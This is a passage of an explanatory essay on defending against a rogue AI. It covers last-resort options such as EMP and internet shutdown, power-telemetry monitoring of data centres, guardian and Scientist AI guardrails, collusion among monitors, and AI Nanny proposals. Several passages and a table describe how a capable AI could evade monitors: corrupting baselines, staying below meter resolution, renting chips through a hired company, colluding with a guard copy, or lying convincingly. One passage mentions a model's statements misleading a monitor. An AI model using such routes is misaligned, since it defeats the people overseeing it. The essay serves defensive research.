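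Unlike most other approaches, hardening works regardless of who built the AI. A developer's careful training protects people only from that developer's models, and if a model is open, anyone who downloads it can undo the training. A laboratory that requires two people to unlock its germ samples is better protected against a rogue AI, a terrorist with an AI assistant and an employee with a grudge.

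### Last resorts against a rogue AI that has spread

If these safeguards failed and a dangerous AI system copied itself around the world, governments would have few good options. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three options that could in principle reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

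One option is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space, where each would send out an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. At its peak the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire. But a windowless building with metal walls would cut the field to a tenth of that, and data centres are often sturdy buildings. Nobody can find out how much equipment would survive without setting off a pulse.

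The pulse from each explosion is also strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. The pulses could also destroy the power grids and telephones that people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI.

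Governments could instead try to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to do this.

| Method | What the United States would have to do | Why the AI might keep communicating |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt routing, the system that directs traffic between networks | Control nearly all of the world's largest network operators at once, most of them probably foreign | It could set up routes through smaller or private networks |
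| Disable the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | Take over the 12 organisations that run the central servers, nine of them American | It could use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect cables and exchange points | Reach hundreds of sites around the world | Satellites, private cables and links within countries would remain |

Shutting down the domain name system is the most feasible of these, and most lookups would probably fail after about a day. But people need website names far more than software does, so the shutdown might hurt the defenders more than the adversary. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. None of the methods would delete the AI, and people would have to hunt for the remaining copies without the internet.

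The third option is to release specialised AI tools. Some, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Others would find and delete its copies. Either type could target the rogue AI more precisely than a nuclear explosion could, but nobody has shown that either would work, and a program built to spread without permission could itself escape control.

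Vermeer's pessimism applies to a narrow case, in which the AI has already spread, or soon will, and can survive without human maintenance. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which are much more promising while the AI is still in a few known places. He therefore gives priority to preventing such a crisis and to planning with other countries before one begins.

Cutting off a few essential supplies may be easier than attacking every computer. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that a rogue AI would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. It might survive in one region with only some of them. The list suggests where to keep AI dependent on people. As long as robots can't run power stations and repair chips without people, an AI system that disabled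 humanity would soon stop working too.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from attacks because they call for different responses. If many AI agents drive each other into a harmful spiral, as trading programs sometimes do, an automatic circuit breaker can stop them, and operators can restart the system soon after. An AI system that is trying to keep control will adapt to each response, so governments need a planned series of increasingly strong measures, from isolating particular machines to shutting down power grids. They must remove the threat before they restore service, since dormant copies on scattered devices could start again when power returned.

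Some scenarios would leave people no way to regain control. Gruetzemacher wants to use the RAND limits to make those scenarios impossible beforehand, for example with robots whose hardware rejects commands that lack a valid cryptographic code, and power stations that people can shut down by hand. The aim is to ensure that people can regain control, even if doing so would be extremely expensive.

He also wants to lower that expense by storing food, protecting medicine supplies and preparing governments to work without their usual networks. Officials may otherwise hesitate until it is too late. Suppose they think an AI system has a 2% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage unless they shut down the networks it uses. The expected loss is $1 trillion, so a shutdown that costs $3 trillion looks too expensive, while one that costs $500 billion looks worthwhile. If a country could manage without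 the internet for a few weeks, its officials could justify acting on much weaker evidence.

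## Could a less capable AI guard against a more capable one?

Officials can act on weak evidence only if it reaches them in time, and the warning may have to come from a guardian AI. If the guardian is less capable than the systems it watches, it will depend heavily on the support its institution can give it.

### What an institution can lend a guardian

A guardian AI has no right to see anyone's records, but it can work for a regulator that does. If the law lets the regulator demand power readings and customer lists from data centres, the guardian can draft the demands and check the answers. The regulator can fine an operator that ignores a demand, however clever the operator or its AI systems are.

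Formal demands can take weeks, so the guardian also needs live access to logs, and sensors in the building that the operator can't alter. A guardian reading the logs live might have noticed the false tip to the Philadelphia police on the first day.

Running many copies would let the guardian watch every facility around the clock, although the copies would probably share its blind spots.

People also have to act on the warnings. The European Union's AI enforcement unit had 36 staff in the summer of 2026. If each warning took one person two hours to check, the whole staff could check 144 in an eight-hour day.

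### Watching a data centre

Suppose a regulator asks a guardian to watch for unexplained computing in a data centre with 20,000 AI chips. The computing could come from a secret training run or a group of rogue agents.

Training is the easier of the two to find. The chips repeat the same cycle of calculations in step, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that looks for this rhythm and does not depend on trusting the operator. It detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

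Only one of the eight tested ways of hiding a training run worked. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, an operator hiding a run also needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. At that false-alarm rate, a regulator watching 1,000 facilities would get about one false alarm a day, which 36 people could easily check.

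Sensors closer to the chips can respond faster. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current that real hardware drew. A monitor learned what permitted work looked like, then flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 20,000 sensors would raise about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so the guardian would have to look for groups of chips that set off alarms together.

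The monitor may also miss hidden training if the operator was already training a model while the monitor was learning what is normal. The monitor therefore has to be in place, with a genuine recording of normal activity, before the operator starts training.

None of this requires the guardian to understand the model being trained. The readings also reveal little about customers' work, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents such monitoring as a minimally invasive option for regulators.

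But a rogue AI that has copied itself into the building may only need to run, without training anything, and most of the customers are also paying to run AI models. To find it, the guardian has to trace each job to someone accountable for it.

Suppose 700 of the chips are running rogue agents, enough for about 10,000 digital workers by Epoch AI's estimate. These chips use about 3.5% of the building's power. If the agents aren't in the job log, the guardian can see that the building is using more power than the logged jobs need. A rogue AI that can edit the log might add a fake customer, but the guardian can check the bank records and find that nobody paid. The AI might then earn some money and rent the chips through a company it hired someone to register. The records would then be accurate, because a real company is paying for real computing, and the guardian could discover the problem only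 by working out what the software is for.

| Task | What the guardian needs | How a more capable system might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare power use with the job log | A meter the operator can't alter | Use too few chips to notice (under 200, if the meter is accurate to 1%) |
| Detect hidden training | Sensors and an honest recording of normal work | Corrupt the recording |
| Match each job to a paying customer | Job, bank and company records | Hire people to set up a real company |
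| Judge what a job is for | An understanding of the software and its likely effects | Use a plan the guardian doesn't recognise |
| Judge whether an explanation is true | An understanding of the subject | Tell a convincing lie |

The first three tasks mainly require access and patience, while the last two require understanding. A regulator can reduce the need for understanding by changing the rules, for instance by requiring every large customer to prove its identity in person and cutting off any unexplained job. This would catch more rogue systems but also burden many honest businesses, and a hired accomplice could still pass the identity check with a genuine passport.

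### Can a specialist beat a more capable generalist?

In a February 2016 post, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, suggested that if someone built a malevolent general AI, people could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. Given the same computing resources, he argued, the narrow AI would win because it could devote all of them to the fight, while the general AI would also have to spend some on taking over the world. LeCun labelled the post as not really serious, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, took the label to apply to this proposal.

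LeCun repeated the claim without the label in 2019, in an online discussion reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He said that a machine designed solely to neutralise an evil superintelligence "will win every time" given similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

The attacks on KataGo partly support him, because a weak player won by specialising in one opponent. The attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo, and a developer could let a guardian AI practise against a frozen copy of the developer's own model in the same way.

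But KataGo could only place stones on a board. A rogue AI could break into a network, pay a laboratory technician or mislead a minister, and a guardian trained to stop network attacks might not recognise the other two as attacks. Its makers could train it on those as well, but each addition would make it less specialised, and its training would still not cover a plan that nobody foresaw.

LeCun still holds this premise. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which he co-wrote, argues that even human intelligence is specialised and only seems general by human standards. That may be true, but a guardian AI still has to specialise in the right task before the attack begins.

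### Can a more capable AI fool an honest guardian?

Companies already use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that both of the usual kinds of monitor have a problem. He said a more capable agent may find loopholes in a small, simple monitor, while a large language model might be clever enough for the job but could itself be deceptive, like a prison guard the inmates can corrupt.

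Bengio's alternative is a "Scientist AI", which predicts what will happen but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, describes how it could act as a guardrail. Before an AI agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a set threshold. It averages over every plausible theory of what is going on, giving more weight to the likelier ones:

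P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action).

Suppose an agent asks to copy a large file to an outside server, and the records fit a routine backup and the theft of a model's weights equally well. The chance of serious harm is 0.1% if the copy is a backup and 40% if it is theft. The average is about 20%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold blocks the copy. It would still block the copy if theft were only 5% likely, because the average would be about 2%. In that case, a monitor that considered only the more likely explanation would allow the copy.

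The Scientist AI would also learn to separate what people say from what is true. Its training data would mark most text as a claim that somebody made, and the AI would have to explain why they made it. This might have helped with Claude Mythos 5, whose statements that it was in a simulation would have misled one of Anthropic's monitors. A Scientist AI would have treated those statements as evidence about the model, and might have considered whether the model was mistaken.

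In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues go further and prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. Training doesn't push it towards this, because it is never rewarded for the effects of its answers. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, plans to use the system to monitor the most advanced AI (LawZero, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026).

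The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it addresses whether the guardian is corrupt but not whether the system it watches can fool it. If the guardian is the less capable of the two, being fooled may be the bigger danger.

Bengio and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that more research was needed to learn whether a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. In the interview, he said a guardrail might need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. He doesn't claim that a much weaker guardrail would be enough, and he called the fully adversarial case "hopeless". An agent that could study which actions the guardrail had rejected might learn where the guardrail makes mistakes.

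He suggests two remedies. The guardrail can estimate how reliable its own answers are and reject any action for which that estimate is too low. The developer can also train the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's errors. But developers can't do this with a rogue AI that someone else built, and the guardrail has to reject more actions as the capability gap grows. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail rejects 2% of them, people have to review 200. If it rejects half, they have to review 5,000 or give up most of the agent's useful work.

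### Could several weaker systems do the job together?

Carlsmith thinks people might get the superhuman help they need by combining weaker, narrower or more specialised systems. In the data centre, one program could read the meters, another could search the code for known attacks and a third could check payments. An older language model could summarise their findings for a person. Each part would be simple enough to test thoroughly.

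But a good plan might look harmless to every part of the arrangement. The network program detects an ordinary file transfer, the payments program an ordinary invoice, and the program that screens laboratory orders an ordinary delivery. To catch the plan, some part has to recognize that the three are connected and identify why the combination is dangerous. If none can, adding more parts of the same kind won't help.

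Developers could use a more capable AI as the guard, but then they would have to worry about its loyalty. Carlsmith distinguishes trusted workers, which people can assume are not plotting against them, from untrusted ones, such as another copy of the AI being guarded against. A copy acting as guard might approve whatever the other copy did.

Carlsmith lists some ways to make such collusion harder. Developers can restrict communication between the two systems and have a third system reword what the guardian reads, which may destroy hidden signals. They can also slip fake misdeeds into the guardian's work and check that it reports them, though a guardian that recognised the fakes could report every one and still let a real misdeed through. He calls relying on untrusted guardians against a superintelligence "an extremely dicey game", since a superintelligence could find ways to collude that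 people would never think of.

These arrangements are also hard to test. Developers can hire a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, but the team's failure to find any proves little if the real adversary is much more capable.

### Who guards against the guardian?

A less capable AI could avoid the need to outwit a more capable one by preventing anyone from building it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed this in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His AI Nanny would monitor the whole world and control a huge number of robots. It would block dangerous technologies for up to 200 years while people worked out how to create a superintelligence safely. It would then hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

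Goertzel calls the Nanny mildly superhuman, but he suggests it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. He answers the worry that it might not recognise a project to build something smarter by comparing it to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison works if the builders are unaided humans, but less well if they have an AI as capable as the Nanny.

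In the comments on Althaus's *LINK* (2011), a post about the essay, Vladimir Nesov objected that a Nanny seems even harder to build than a superintelligence that is safe in general, because its designers would still have to give it the right goals and would also have to specify a particular job. Goertzel considers a Nanny much easier, because it would not have to keep its goals intact while redesigning itself. He also denies that power would corrupt it, since corruption is a feature of human psychology. But he admits that it might misinterpret its goals and then refuse to let anyone correct them.

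In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin proposes keeping the guardian below superintelligence, because a superintelligent one would bring back all the control problems it was meant to solve. His "AI police" would get their strength from data and the resources of a state. He expects the secret service of a nuclear superpower to build the system, use it to gain dominance over other countries, and then monitor everyone who might create a dangerous AI. He calls this "dangerous but realistic" and lists corruption and a mafia state among the dangers.

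Turchin's version shows the risk of using authority to make up for limited intelligence. The weaker the guardian's judgement, the more it has to see and the more power it needs, and anyone who captures it gets all of that power. A rogue AI may not even need to capture a guardian that can cut off any data centre. It could plant false evidence so that the guardian cuts off the computers that run the defenders' own systems. Philby similarly used his post in MI6 to protect the Soviet agents he was supposed to catch.

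In the 2019 discussion, the neuroscientist Tony Zador suggested well-armed robots that would protect people from other robots. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the idea "frankly terrifying", and Bengio took him to mean that the protectors might have the wrong goals too. LeCun answered that defensive AI would be like a police force with authority only over AI systems. Even with that formal limit, a mistaken shutdown could hurt people, because hospitals and banks also run on computers.

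A safer design would let the guardian monitor a great deal but give it little power to act alone. For example, it could disconnect a few hundred chips for an hour, after which a person would have to approve any extension. A separate team with its own meters could check its work. If 1,000 facilities together produced one false alarm a day, pausing a few hundred chips for an hour would be a nuisance, but automatically shutting down a whole data centre every day would be intolerable. However, a fast adversary could finish its attack while the guardian waited for permission to do more.

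### What if one company has the strongest AI?

A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. In 2026 the leading companies were only a few months apart, so a customer who distrusted one company's model could have another company's check it. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large capability gap. The public might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude", because every other guardian might be too weak.

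The company would then have extraordinary power even if its AI did exactly what its makers wanted. The police and the army would depend on a system that might be loyal to the company or its chief executive. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. Bengio now thinks that a small group of people using AI to seize power may be more likely than AI escaping human control.

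Keeping several companies level would help but is difficult, and according to the post, a closer race leaves each of them less time for safety. Independent guardians are also expensive. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, LawZero has raised about $35 million, while a Scientist AI as large as the leading models would cost billions.

A government could still control the meters, customer checks and power switches itself, because none of them requires the strongest AI. It could also require companies to admit outside inspectors. But if the guardian AI found a computing job it couldn't understand in the leading company's data centre, the only system able to explain the job might be the one running it.
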